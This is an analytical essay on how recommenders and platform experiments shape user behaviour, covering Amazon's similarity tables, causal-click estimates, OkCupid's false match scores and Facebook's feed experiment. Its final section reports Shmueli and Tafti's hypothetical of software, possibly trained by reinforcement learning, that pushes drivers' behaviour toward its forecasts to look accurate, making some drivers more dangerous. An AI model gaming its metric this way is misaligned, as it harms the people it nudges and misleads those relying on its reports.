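Older recommenders searched for customers whose purchases resembled the visitor's. This was too slow for Amazon, which by 2003 had more than 29 million customers and several million products, and had to produce suggestions within about half a second. Linden and colleagues compared products instead, and did so in advance. For each product, the software finds everyone who bought it, lists what else they bought, calculates how similar the product is to each of those items, and stores the closest matches in a table. When a visitor arrives, the software only has to look up the matches for products she has bought or rated, merge them and show her the strongest. This works even for someone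 with two or three purchases.

Amazon's patent application, *Collaborative recommendations using item-to-item similarity mappings* (2000), describes rebuilding the table about once a week and counting each customer only once per product, so that someone who bought 4,000 copies of a book could not push it up the lists. It also describes dropping pairs of products with fewer than three buyers in common, because such a small overlap may be due to chance.

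Simply counting shared buyers would put bestsellers on every list. The application gives the example of a product with 300 buyers. It shares 20 of them with a product that also has 300 buyers, and 25 with one that has 30,000. The second overlap is larger, but it is a tiny part of the bestseller's sales. A common way to allow for this is cosine similarity:

similarity = buyers of both ÷ √(buyers of A × buyers of B)

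The name comes from geometry. If each product is represented as a list with one entry per customer, 1 for those who bought it and 0 for the rest, the formula gives the cosine of the angle between two lists. The score is 0 when no one bought both products and 1 when exactly the same people bought each one. In the patent example, the first pair scores 20 ÷ √(300 × 300) = 0.067 and the pair with the bestseller scores 25 ÷ √(300 × 30,000) = 0.008.

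*The history of Amazon's recommendation algorithm*, the company's own account on Amazon Science, describes a related measure that compared how likely buyers of A were to buy B with how likely the average customer was. Amazon took several years after 2003 to find and correct a mistake in it. Suppose that one in every 1,000 purchases is a certain brand of bin bags. A customer who makes ten purchases has about a 1% chance of buying the bags, and one who makes fifty has about a 5% chance. If the buyers of some novel make fifty purchases each and the average customer makes ten, the novel's buyers will seem five times as likely to want bin bags, only because they buy more overall. Amazon's researchers fixed this by comparing the chances per purchase instead of per customer, and Amazon Science reports that this greatly improved the recommendations.

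That correction allows for who the buyers are. It does nothing about purchases that people made because Amazon suggested them.

### Two books on one page

Suppose that 1,000 people buy book A and 100 buy book B, including 50 who buy both. Amazon then starts showing B on A's page. In a second period of the same length, another 1,000 people buy A and another 100 buy B for their own reasons, including 50 who buy both. Another 30 of the new buyers of A also buy B, but only because they saw it on A's page.

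| Sales so far | Bought A | Bought B | Bought both | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first period | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 0.158 |
| After the second, had Amazon not suggested B | 2,000 | 200 | 100 | 0.158 |
| After the second, with the suggestion | 2,000 | 230 | 130 | 0.192 |

The suggestion has raised the similarity score by about a fifth, so B is more likely to keep its place on A's page when the computer next rebuilds its table.

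The effect matters most when products compete for space. Suppose a third book, C, began with the same sales as B and the same overlap with A, but the page had room for only one suggestion and Amazon happened to choose B. C's score would still be 0.158. An engineer who saw the new table would conclude that A's readers prefer B to C, although the two books differed only in exposure.

If the suggestion keeps adding 30 sales per period and nothing else changes, the similarity levels off at 80 ÷ √(1,000 × 130) = 0.222. It would rise further only if a higher score brought more sales, for example by moving B to the top of the list.

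The heading "customers who bought this also bought" is still true, but it has become weaker evidence. A shopper will probably take it as a report of what other readers chose for themselves, but 30 of those 130 readers chose B because of the heading. Susser and colleagues would call this influence manipulation only if Amazon intended shoppers to overlook it. Nothing in the published method suggests that Amazon did, and the heading at least gives shoppers a rough idea of why they are seeing the book.

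### How many clicks would have happened anyway

In the example, the suggestion causes 30 sales by assumption. A real shop would have to estimate this number, and an estimate based on clicks would usually be too high. The 50 people in the second period who would have bought both books anyway may also click the suggestion to reach B, since it is right in front of them. The shop would then attribute 80 sales to the suggestion.

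Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, tried to separate the two kinds of click on Amazon. In their example, a shopper looking at winter gloves clicks on a suggested hat. They call this a causal click if she would never have looked at the hat otherwise. They call it a convenience click if she was shopping for winter clothes and would have searched for a hat next, so the suggestion only saved her some effort.

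The study used browsing records from 2.1 million people who had installed Microsoft's Bing toolbar in Internet Explorer and agreed to share their data. The records covered 23 million visits to Amazon product pages between September 2013 and May 2014. Codes in Amazon's web addresses showed whether each visitor had arrived through a search, a recommendation or some other route. By a simple count, about 30% of visits came through recommendations, and for shoes and clothing it was more than half.

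To find out how many of those visits the suggestions had caused, Sharma and colleagues looked for days when traffic to one product suddenly jumped while interest in the products suggested beside it stayed flat. If hundreds of people visit the gloves' page and no more people than usual search for the hat, the visitors have probably not brought extra demand for hats. Additional clicks from the gloves to the hat must then come from people who would not have looked for it themselves.

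Many surges fail this test. When the writer George Saunders went on television to promote *Tenth of December*, some viewers probably also looked for his older books, and would have found them without Amazon's recommendations. Sharma and colleagues therefore set two conditions. Visits to a product had to jump to at least five times their usual level, five times the previous day's level and five times the previous week's average. Direct visits to the suggested products (those from searching or browsing) could vary by no more than 30% of the size of the jump. They found 4,774 surges across 4,126 products, and about nine in ten surges met the second condition.

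Suppose a surge brings 200 extra visitors to a page and six extra clicks on its suggestions. The causal click rate is 6 ÷ 200, or 3%, which is close to the average Sharma and colleagues found. Now suppose the page had 100 visitors in the week before the surge, and they clicked on suggestions 12 times. At 3%, the suggestions caused three of those clicks, and the other nine would have happened anyway. Across all the products, Sharma and colleagues estimate that suggestions caused about a quarter of the clicks on them.

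If that proportion held for every kind of suggestion on the site, recommendations would have caused about 8% of visits to product pages, not 30%. A randomised experiment cited by Sharma and colleagues gives some support to a figure of that size. In 2012 a Latin American shopping site showed recommendations to some of the 600,000 people in the experiment and not to others, and the recommendations increased page views per person by 5% to 9%.

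The toolbar did not record purchases, because Amazon encrypts those pages. The estimate of a quarter therefore applies to product views, and recommendations may have caused a larger or smaller share of the purchases that followed clicks on them. Someone who clicks on a hat she had never considered may be less likely to buy it than someone who was already looking for one. Sharma and colleagues also mention a 2009 experiment that did measure sales, with 155,000 customers of a mobile games platform. Personalised recommendations could have raised sales there by an estimated 3.6% at most.

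Sharma and colleagues regard a quarter as an upper limit. They assumed that none of the visitors before the surge was already interested in the suggested product, which makes the causal share as large as it could be. They also measured one page at a time. If Amazon removed every suggestion, shoppers would learn to search more and find some of the products they now reach through suggestions.

Other features of the method could make the estimate too low, so the upper limit is less certain. Requiring steady demand favours products whose suggestions interested few people, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this lowers the click rate. People drawn to a page by a television programme may also browse less than ordinary visitors. Sharma and colleagues checked several such differences. Leaving out the Christmas season had no significant effect, and discounts did not seem to explain the surges,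 although past prices could be checked for only 30 products, by hand. But e-books and shoppers with a strong interest in the type of product they were visiting were over-represented.

For the two books, the result suggests the feedback loop is weaker than click records imply. Convenience purchases do not distort the similarity score, because those sales would have been recorded anyway. If suggestions caused a quarter of the purchases made through them, the same share as for clicks, there would be 17 buyers on top of the 50 who wanted both books, and the similarity would rise to 0.178 instead of 0.192.

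Even a causal click need not be a change of taste, since the hat may only have brought out a latent preference.

### Whether readers found it harder to change genre

Learning whether Amazon changes what people like requires following customers for years. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) attempted this with public book ratings from 1998 to 2018. It tests the writer Shoshana Zuboff's argument that companies profit from predicting their customers and that the surest way to predict people is to shape what they do. If Amazon had followed that logic, its customers' preferences should have become harder to change.

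Rystrøm used a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which Rakova and Chowdhury devised in 2019 for MovieLens. It is supposed to capture how much effort a user must make before her ratings show that she has moved on from a category such as thrillers. The calculation has four steps.

1. Give each book a relevance between 0 and 1 for each category. Amazon's data had no such scores, so Rystrøm inferred them from how often category labels appear together on the same books.
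2. For each user and each quarter of a year, multiply the stars she gave each book by its relevance to thrillers, and add up the results. Rystrøm treats this total as her revealed preference for thrillers. A five-star rating for a pure thriller adds 5, and one for a romance with a thriller relevance of 0.4 adds 2.
3. Work out her normal range, from two standard deviations below her recent average to two above it. Rystrøm averages these limits across categories.
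4. Find each time her total goes from above the range to below it. The Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of the quarterly totals in between.

For example, suppose for simplicity that a reader's range stays fixed at 3 to 12. Her quarterly totals for thrillers are 14, 9, 6 and 2. She starts above the range and ends below it, so her Barrier-to-Exit is 9 + 6 = 15. A reader whose totals go 14, 6, 2 has a barrier of only 6. A reader who drops straight from 14 to 2 leaves the category as easily as possible, but she is left out rather than given a barrier of zero, because there are no quarters in between to add up.

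The original data contained about 51 million ratings from 15 million users. Rystrøm kept the roughly 350,000 users who had posted more than 20 ratings, and just over 50,000 of them had at least one change of preference by this definition. After adjusting for how many ratings each person posted during the change, Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over 20 years. The rate stayed the same when Rystrøm removed some categories that fitted the statistical model badly.

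The result could mean that Amazon's suggestions made it harder for readers to leave a genre, that readers changed for other reasons, or that only the ratings changed. Rystrøm concludes that it did become harder for these particular users to change their preferences, but that the study provides no "smoking gun" for manipulation. The first claim seems too strong, since the ratings may be all that changed.

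There is no record of which books Amazon suggested to anyone, and no comparison group that bought books without suggestions. Amazon's software also relied mainly on browsing and purchases, and ratings were only a small part of what it used. A customer could have changed her suggestions by buying cookbooks without rating any. People rate films on MovieLens to get better recommendations, but Amazon reviewers write largely for other shoppers.

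The people in the study are also unusual. They make up about one in 300 of the original users, and most had only one measurable change of preference during the period. The trend therefore comes mainly from comparing people who left a category in, say, 2005 with different people who left one in 2015. Very few changes date from the early years, so those few strongly influence the slope. By 2015 far more people were shopping online, and the ones who reviewed dozens of books may have been a different sort of reader than before.

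The measure also adds bad ratings to the total, so a reader who gives five thrillers one star each has the same revealed preference as one who gives a single thriller five stars. A reader who tires of writing reviews looks the same as one who has lost interest in thrillers. If Amazon became better at finding thrillers that a reader enjoys, she would give them more stars before moving on, and her barrier would rise even though nothing was holding her back.

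Rystrøm therefore found a small and steady trend in how prolific reviewers rated books. The recommender's influence could explain the trend, but so could a change in who was reviewing. Rystrøm suggests two better approaches. Companies could audit their own complete records, if someone else can verify the results, or researchers could create fake accounts, control how they behave, and record what the recommender shows each one.

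### What repeated retraining does to variety

Outsiders rarely get both complete records and a comparison group, so many researchers study the loop in simulations. Because the researchers decide what the simulated users like, they can check whether a recommender has served those tastes or distorted the record of them.

The problem with the two books is usually called algorithmic confounding, a name that comes from Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt's *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017). It occurs when a company tries to learn people's tastes from their behaviour without accounting for the recommendations that influenced it. A customer's tastes affect what she picks today and, through her past choices, what the software shows her today. A model that ignores the recommendations will therefore confuse the effect of her tastes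 with the effect of what she was shown.

Each simulated community had 100 users with fixed tastes. In each round, every user picked one item they had not picked before. Users had a good idea of how much they would enjoy each item, but they also favoured items near the top of their lists. A user would pick the tenth item over the first only if they expected to enjoy it more than about six times as much. Chaney and colleagues report that other settings gave the same results.

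They compared four ordinary recommenders with one that ordered items at random and an ideal one that was given everyone's true tastes. To measure how alike two users had become, they divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Some similarity is good, since people with the same tastes ought to choose many of the same things, so they used the ideal recommender to measure how much similarity the users' tastes could justify.

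When Chaney and colleagues trained the recommenders only once, users became slightly more alike than their tastes justified, then drifted back to the ideal level. When the researchers retrained the recommenders after every round, as companies regularly do, this excess similarity grew with each cycle under all four ordinary methods. It did not make users enjoy their choices more. The users who enjoyed their choices least tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to another user's.

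Users' tastes were fixed in this simulation, so only their behaviour changed. A company that saw its customers' purchases converge like this might well wrongly infer that their tastes were converging. Chaney and colleagues suggest giving some observations more weight than others to compensate for what the recommender promoted. In a preliminary test, this made users' behaviour more varied and left them better off. This method requires a record of what the system recommended, which they urge companies to keep. *T-RECS* (2021), a software tool for simulating the social effects of recommenders, includes a rebuilt version of their experiment.

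Evidence from real customers is mixed. Some studies find that recommendations lead each person to buy a wider range of things while concentrating total sales on fewer products. Both can happen if people start buying the same new products. Other studies, including ones on Spotify, find that recommendations narrow what individuals choose.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, tried to explain the disagreement with a simulation based on the Amazon purchase histories of 1,021 Americans, who had volunteered their data, and the listening histories of 366 Last.fm users. The items in the Amazon data seem to be kinds of product, such as coffee or electrical outlets, not particular brands. The simulation ran for two years, with the recommender retrained monthly. Each time a simulated shopper bought something, she followed the recommender with a fixed probability,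 which Barlacchi and colleagues call the adoption rate. Otherwise she chose for herself among popular items, things she had bought before and a few unfamiliar ones.

At the end of the two years, shoppers with higher adoption rates in the Amazon simulation had generally made slightly more varied purchases, and Last.fm listeners with higher rates had clearly more varied listening. But total sales on Amazon became more concentrated. Barlacchi and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and close to 1 when a few items take nearly all sales. With one of the eight recommenders they tried, the coefficient rose from 0.71 when no one followed the recommendations to 0.95 when everyone always did. With the same recommender, raising the adoption rate from 20% to 80% increased sales of coffee, the most popular item, by 36% and cut sales of electrical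 outlets by 86%.

The method closest to Amazon's item-to-item filtering had much milder effects. It moved some sales towards less popular items, probably because shoppers can follow a table of similar products from one obscure item to another without passing through a bestseller. So the loop's effect on variety depends a good deal on the algorithm.

Barlacchi and colleagues also followed each simulated group over time, and found that individual variety fell month after month at every adoption rate. Their conclusion that the gain in individual variety is an illusion doesn't follow, because variety fell even at an adoption rate of zero, where nobody follows the recommender. The recommender therefore cannot be the only cause of the decline. The simulated shoppers' own habits are a likelier cause, since most of their independent choices come from what is popular or what they have bought before.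 A purchase history may also become more uneven just by getting longer, because shoppers buy coffee repeatedly and an electrical outlet only once.

Comparing groups with different adoption rates at the same date isolates the recommender's effect. In the Amazon simulation, this comparison shows individual shoppers' choices becoming a little more varied with most recommenders, while choices across the whole market become less varied. The result depends on how realistic the simulated shoppers are.

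### What Amazon has changed since

The browsing records that Sharma and colleagues used are more than twelve years old, and Rystrøm's ratings end in 2018. Amazon's software has changed since then. According to Communications of the ACM's *How Today's Recommender Systems Use Machine Learning*, Amazon now makes many types of recommendation, based on what customers have viewed as well as what they have bought. Amazon Science's history, which runs to 2019, also describes the company's work on accounting for favourite brands and styles, timing suggestions (for nappies, say, when a family is about to run out), and distinguishing between people who share an account. It gives no figures for how many sales any of this causes.

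In 2014 an Amazon team began building a neural network to recommend films on Prime Video by predicting what each customer would watch. The first version did worse than a list of the fortnight's most popular films, because it didn't account for people mostly wanting recent releases. The team then trained it on viewing histories in date order to predict what customers would watch in the next week or two. To score it, they checked whether a customer had watched at least one of its top six suggestions in the two weeks after the training data ended. The network did twice as well as item-to-item filtering, an improvement that an Amazon executive called a "once-in-a-decade leap".

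This test counts a film the customer would have watched anyway as a success, and a film she would have loved but never came across as a failure. The network was much better at predicting what people would watch, but the test could not show whether the network changed what they watched.

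## Experiments at OkCupid and Facebook that altered users to measure them

Before two users of the dating site OkCupid have exchanged any messages, the site shows them a "match percentage" that predicts how compatible they are. Christian Rudder, one of the site's founders, reported in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (2014) that this number was very good at predicting which pairs would talk at length and exchange contact details. But he also wondered whether it worked "just because we tell people it does".

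OkCupid could not tell from its ordinary records whether pairs with high match scores got along because they were compatible or because they had seen a high score, since every high-scoring pair had seen one. It therefore showed some pairs false scores.

### How OkCupid calculates a match

*OKCupid* (Malysz, 2016) explains the calculation. Users answer questions on subjects from films to religion. For each question, they also choose the answer they would like a partner to give and rate its importance as "irrelevant" (0 points), "a little important" (1), "somewhat important" (10), "very important" (50) or "mandatory" (250).

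Suppose Ben and Clara have both answered two questions, on smoking and on having children. Ben gives smoking 50 points and children 10, while Clara gives smoking 10 and children 50. Each likes the other's answer on smoking and dislikes the other's answer on children. Clara earns 50 of Ben's 60 points, or 83%, but Ben earns only 10 of Clara's 60, or 17%. The site multiplies the two percentages and takes the square root:

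match = √(0.83 × 0.17) = 37%

A plain average would give 50%, so this method favours pairs who would both be satisfied. The site also lowers the scores of pairs who have answered few of the same questions, so Ben and Clara would see a score below 37%.

### False scores and real conversations

OkCupid first took pairs with a true match score of 30% and told them it was 90%. Later it also told good matches that they were bad. *Does Homogamy Matter* (Wade, 2014) reports that the full experiment covered pairs with true scores of 30%, 60% and 90%, who were shown random scores that were wrong two-thirds of the time. Rudder counted an exchange of four messages as a conversation. *OkCupid set up bad dates in 'an experiment'* (CNNMoney, 2014) gives the share of first messages that led to a conversation for the highest and lowest scores.

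| True score | Shown as 30% | Shown as 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 17% |
| 90% | 16% | 20% |

Among pairs shown a 30% match score, good matches had more conversations than bad ones (16% against 10%). They couldn't see their true score, so the difference must have come from what they found in each other's profiles and messages. Displaying a higher score also increased conversations, by seven percentage points for bad matches and four for good ones.

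The experiment suggests that real compatibility, as the formula measures it, accounts for three to six points of the ten-point gap between the 10% and the 20%, and the displayed number for the rest. In normal use, OkCupid shows true scores, so its records would contain only those two figures, and an analyst might credit the whole gap to the matching formula.

The false scores also affected who sent a first message, which complicates the comparison. Malysz reports that for bad matches, the chance of a first message was 14.2% when the site showed a 30% match and 16.9% when it showed 90%. The displayed score probably also changed how people behaved once they had started writing. For the extra senders alone to have raised the conversation rate from 10% to 17%, more than half of them would have had to end up in conversations, which seems implausible even if they were unusually keen.

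Rudder concluded that "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth". This conclusion depends on the difference between 17% and 16%, and he gives no sample sizes. OkCupid would have needed about 190 first messages in each group to distinguish 10% from 17% with reasonable confidence, about 1,300 to distinguish 17% from 20%, and about 11,000 to distinguish 16% from 17%. A site with millions of users could have reached those numbers, but Rudder said the experiment involved only a small number of them.

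Small web experiments can be badly wrong. Kohavi (2026) describes one with 919 visits that reported an effect of 55%. Three repetitions, each with about two million users or more, found an effect below 1%.

Exchanging four messages is also a weak test of compatibility. A user who commented on Rudder's post argued that the result shows only that people trust the site enough to give each other a chance. She had sat through two-hour dates with people who bored her, hoping things would improve because the site had scored them above 90%. Rudder says that exchanges of contact details followed the same pattern, with noisier data, but these also usually happen before people meet. A review by the psychologist Eli Finkel and others, quoted in The New York Times, found no compelling evidence that matching sites' algorithms work. OkCupid's result is some evidence that its score predicts who will start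 talking, but it doesn't show that the score predicts who will be happy together.

### What random assignment adds

OkCupid's experiment was an elaborate form of A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product. The groups are alike on average in every other way, so any difference too large to be chance must come from the version they saw. In a more ordinary test, OkCupid took a small sample of profiles and hid the written text half the time. It found that the text made up less than 10% of what other users thought of a person.

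Without random assignment, users leaving can distort a comparison, as with the cooking clips. On 15 January 2013, OkCupid removed every photo from the site for seven hours and compared the results with a normal Tuesday. Fortune's *OkCupid we experiment on users too* (2014) reports that people replied to first messages 44% more often. But use of the site fell, and the people who stayed may have been more willing to talk than those who left. They still cared about looks. When the photos came back, 2,200 people were in the middle of conversations, which Rudder says "melted away".

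Some tests that advertisers run on large platforms are called A/B tests but don't assign people at random. The platform shows each advertisement to the people it predicts will click, so the two groups differ from the start.

### Facebook's week of altered feeds

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports Facebook's best-known experiment, which tested whether people catch emotions from what their friends post. The experiment gave users no false information. It ran from 11 to 18 January 2012 and included 689,003 people who used the site in English.

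Facebook withheld some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Each time a user loaded the feed, the software left out each post of the kind being withheld with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user's ID number. Users could still find the missing posts on their friends' pages, and might see them in the feed at another time. Direct messages were unaffected.

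Losing posts might change how people behave regardless of what the posts contain, so each experimental group had its own control group, which lost a similar share of all posts at random. Positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts, so the right comparison for someone who lost 10% of positive posts was someone who lost 4.68% of all posts. Negative words appeared in 22.4% of posts, so the corresponding figure for negative posts was 2.24%.

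Facebook classified posts with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that contains lists of positive and negative words. A post counted as positive if it had at least one positive word, and negative if it had at least one negative word. Facebook used the same program to measure the percentage of positive and negative words in users' own status updates, and compared the results with those of control groups.

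| Posts withheld | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 points | +0.04 points |
| Negative | +0.06 points | −0.07 points |

These effects are very small. The people who posted that week wrote about 200 words each on average, so a fall of 0.1 percentage points means one fewer positive word for every five people. Kramer and colleagues also express the effects as fractions of the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ from one another. They report the largest as 0.02 and the smallest as 0.001, though the smaller figure is probably a misprint, because the test statistic beside it implies about 0.01.

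Kramer and colleagues argue that small effects matter on a site of Facebook's size. They calculate that even an effect size of 0.001 would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions per day in early 2013.

The experiment had a larger effect on how much people wrote. People shown fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words than their control group, or six or seven fewer per person. Showing people fewer negative posts reduced writing by only 0.3%. Kramer and colleagues describe the experiment as one of Facebook's tests of which content users find engaging, and the larger drop is fairly clear evidence that they find positive posts engaging.

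### Whether the words show a change of mood

Kramer and colleagues conclude that friends' emotions influence "our own moods", but they measured only vocabulary. They defend this by saying the program's word counts correlate with people's own reports of well-being and with physiological measures. That makes the counts a reasonable rough measure, but doesn't show that a change of one word in a thousand reflects a change in feeling.

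Word counting makes mistakes, such as counting the "happy" in "not happy" as positive. But these mistakes should be about equally common in the experimental and control groups, so they would tend to hide an effect rather than create one.

A more serious possibility is that users adjusted what they posted to suit what they saw. Someone with a gloomy feed may decide not to mention her holiday, even though she feels as good about it as before. Kramer and colleagues answer a related objection, that users merely copied their friends' language, by arguing that copying can't easily explain why people wrote more positive words when Facebook withheld negative posts. But tact could explain it, since people may feel freer to share good news when nobody else seems to be having a bad week.

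Facebook could have asked a random sample from each group how they felt. The paper reports no such survey, so it is good evidence that the feed slightly changed what people wrote, but much weaker evidence that it changed their moods.

### Consent, deception and telling people afterwards

Both experiments caused an outcry when they became public in 2014, though for partly different reasons. OkCupid had given people false information about something they cared about. A commenter on Rudder's post who had run psychology experiments accepted the photo and profile-text tests as ordinary A/B tests, but said of the false scores, "You're just lying to people." He suggested that OkCupid set up an independent group to review its more unusual experiments.

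The dispute over Facebook was mostly about consent. Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by agreeing to the site's Data Use Policy when they joined. Few people would expect that policy to cover an experiment on their emotions, and it gave them no chance to refuse this one. The Common Rule, the United States rules for research on people, treats informed consent and a chance to opt out as best practice in most cases, but Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow it. Cornell University, where Guillory and Hancock worked, decided its own research rules did not apply either, because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

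In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014), Inder Verma, editor-in-chief of the journal that published the study, defended the decision to publish but said that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with the principles of consent and opting out.

OkCupid did tell users about the false scores afterwards, a step researchers call debriefing. *Public Attitudes Towards Social Media Field Experiments* (Straub, Burton and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that fewer than 30% of papers mention any debriefing. But OkCupid's debriefing may have missed the users with the most reason to complain. In the radio interview *It's Not OK Cupid* (2014), Zwillich and Rudder discussed the worry that someone had passed over a good match because of a false low score. Rudder replied that the site had notified every user who sent a message under a false score. By this account,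 a user who saw 30%, believed it and never wrote might never have learned that the true score was 90%.

Like the altered film predictions, OkCupid's false scores were a hidden influence in Susser and colleagues' sense. Facebook's experiment is a less clear case. Users who assumed that the feed showed what Facebook thought most relevant were wrong that week, and the researchers needed them not to know. But users had never understood the feed very precisely. Both experiments would probably count as manipulation on Klenk's account, since neither company chose its method to show users reasons for acting as they did.

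### The reply that every feed is an experiment

Defenders of the companies point out that a feed influences people whether or not anyone measures the effect. Marginal Revolution's *Why Do Experiments Make People Uneasy?* (2019) describes every change Facebook makes as an A/B test "in which one arm is never run". If Facebook had changed its ranking formula for everybody and this had made cheerful posts rarer, far more people would have been affected, and there would have been no control group to compare them with.

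Rudder similarly argued that if the formula were worthless and OkCupid never tested it, the company might go on misleading four million people. In his view, the experiment disadvantaged a small group to keep the site good for everyone, including that group. He agreed with the interviewer that OkCupid had run the experiment for its own purposes and not for the public good.

This reply is strong when a company is choosing between two versions it might adopt, but weaker when one version exists only for the experiment. OkCupid was never going to show false scores to all its users, so the test did not protect the people who saw them from a worse policy. They could benefit only from what the company learned.

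Another claim is that people object to experiments inconsistently. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies in which 5,873 people judged decisions by invented officials. In one, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some participants read that he had it printed on doctors' badges, others that he put it on posters, and others that he randomly assigned patients to one or the other to find out which worked better. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges scored 3.93 on average, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

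Readers were not told whether the patients in these stories had consented. In the four studies where Meyer and colleagues analysed people's comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that the people affected had not agreed to it or been told. Fewer than 1% of those who read about an official imposing a policy on everyone made that complaint.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) argue in *Experimentation Aversion* that the averages are misleading. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy, another 30% can't eat peanuts, and a restaurant randomly gives customers a dessert containing one or the other. Each dessert is objectionable to 30% of people, but the experiment is objectionable to 60%, even if none of them dislikes experiments. When Dietvorst and colleagues adjusted for this in seven of the nine scenarios, the experiments did no worse than people's least favourite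 policy.

In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020), each of 1,955 participants therefore judged both policies and the experiment. About 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy, which the dessert argument can't explain. But 37% ranked the experiment best of the three options, and in a scenario about driverless cars, the average participant preferred the experiment to their less favoured policy.

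Dietvorst and colleagues also criticise the hospital story because only the version with an experiment shows the director withholding one of two possibly life-saving measures from some patients for no stated reason. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) questions how widespread the effect is. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) replies that long descriptions may have made participants in the newer studies inattentive. A substantial minority of people seem to object to some tests of policies they accept, but not to experiments in general.

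These findings may help explain unease about ordinary A/B tests, but they don't rebut the criticism of OkCupid. As Dietvorst and colleagues note, lying to customers about their matches would be objectionable even without an experiment. Facebook's case is less clear, since people might also object to a permanent policy of hiding their friends' good news.

### Measuring influence without exerting it

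OkCupid could have answered its main question without false scores by hiding the percentage from a random sample of pairs and checking whether good matches still had more conversations than bad ones. Comparing these pairs with others who saw their true scores would also have shown how much displaying the score affects conversations in normal use. Only the finding about the "myth" of compatibility required deception. Hiding the scores would still have changed users' experience, and some would have missed information they wanted.

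Facebook also had a way to study emotional contagion without altering feeds. Kramer co-wrote *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014), which used the weather instead. Rain changes the emotional content of people's posts, and the researchers found that it also affected the posts of their friends in other cities where it was not raining. Rain in one city should not affect someone in a dry one except through other people, so the weather serves as a natural experiment, much like the sudden surges of traffic on Amazon.

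Ferrara and Yang (2015) were concerned about the ethics of altering feeds, so in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* they only observed a week of activity on Twitter. They recorded what a random sample of users posted and what they had seen, then used a statistical baseline to discount some other explanations. This avoids interfering with users, but observation alone leaves more room for error than an experiment because friends often have similar lives and react to the same events.

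Natural experiments can only measure the effects of changes that happen to occur. Researchers can use rainfall to study how friends' posts affect people, but rain doesn't change Facebook's ranking formula, so they can't use it to learn what a different formula would do. Learning that reliably usually requires giving different feeds to similar people.

The smaller an effect is, the more people a company also has to subject to it to measure it. For a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, researchers need about 40,000 people in each group, and for an effect of 0.01 they need nearly 160,000. Facebook had about 155,000 in each group. Even when the average effect is that small, a few people could still have been badly affected.

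Asking users for consent would make such experiments fairer but could change the results. Users who knew that Facebook was hiding cheerful posts would read their feeds differently, and those who agreed to take part might differ from those who refused. One compromise is to ask people in advance whether they would join certain kinds of experiments, without telling them when one is running, and to debrief them afterwards. Researchers working independently of a platform can recruit volunteers on these terms, but a company would have to choose to offer them.

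The outcry over Facebook's experiment gave companies a reason to say less about their tests. According to Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, several companies that ran experiments with academics stopped working with them. Companies can still test their products without academics, so users may be part of just as many experiments while the public learns less from them.

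## Forecasts that become accurate by changing behaviour

On OkCupid, badly matched pairs were more likely to talk when the site told them they were a good match, so a false forecast partly came true. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) describes how a company that sells forecasts could influence people's behaviour to make those forecasts look more accurate.

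In one hypothetical example, a ride-sharing or social media company wants to sell an insurer risk scores for drivers. They agree to measure risk by how much a driver uses the company's app while driving, and to forecast it seven days ahead. The insurer first asks for a demonstration, so the company forecasts app use for a sample of drivers and gives the insurer the forecasts. During the week, the company's software tracks each driver and adjusts the number and type of notifications to push the driver's app use towards the forecast. The forecasts prove very accurate, and the insurer buys scores for other drivers.

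The insurer wanted to avoid dangerous drivers, but the company has made some drivers more dangerous so that it can sell the insurer a way to identify them. Some drivers may become safer, because the software sends fewer notifications to anyone who was forecast to be low-risk but drives more dangerously than predicted. But if the model wrongly rates a careful driver as high-risk, the software will send that driver more notifications until they drive as dangerously as predicted.

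Software can make its forecasts more accurate by changing users' behaviour even if nobody at the company planned it. Shmueli and Tafti suggest that this could happen through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a higher numerical reward. If engineers reward the software when behaviour closely matches its forecasts, it can earn the reward by changing the behaviour. The engineers might choose that reward out of malice or short-sightedness, or by mistake. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the software has an incentive to change people whatever the engineers' reason. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, only deliberate cases would be manipulation.

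### What the insurer can tell from the error

Statisticians divide the expected squared error of a forecast into three parts:

error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is how much drivers differ from one another when the company has the same data on them. Bias is the true average for such drivers minus the average forecast. Variance is how much the forecast would change if the company trained its model on a different sample. Researchers who work on prediction usually treat people's behaviour as fixed and try to improve the model.

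When the company also nudges the drivers, Shmueli and Tafti show that the formula becomes:

error = noise under the nudge + (average effect of the nudge + bias)² + variance

Suppose drivers of a certain type spend an average of 10 minutes a day on the app while driving, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, so the noise is 25. The model forecasts 14 minutes on average, so the bias is 10 − 14 = −4. Let the variance of the model's forecasts be 1.

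| What the company does | Noise | (Nudge + bias)² | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | (0 − 4)² = 16 | 1 | 42 |
| Corrects the model | 25 | (0 + 0)² = 0 | 1 | 26 |
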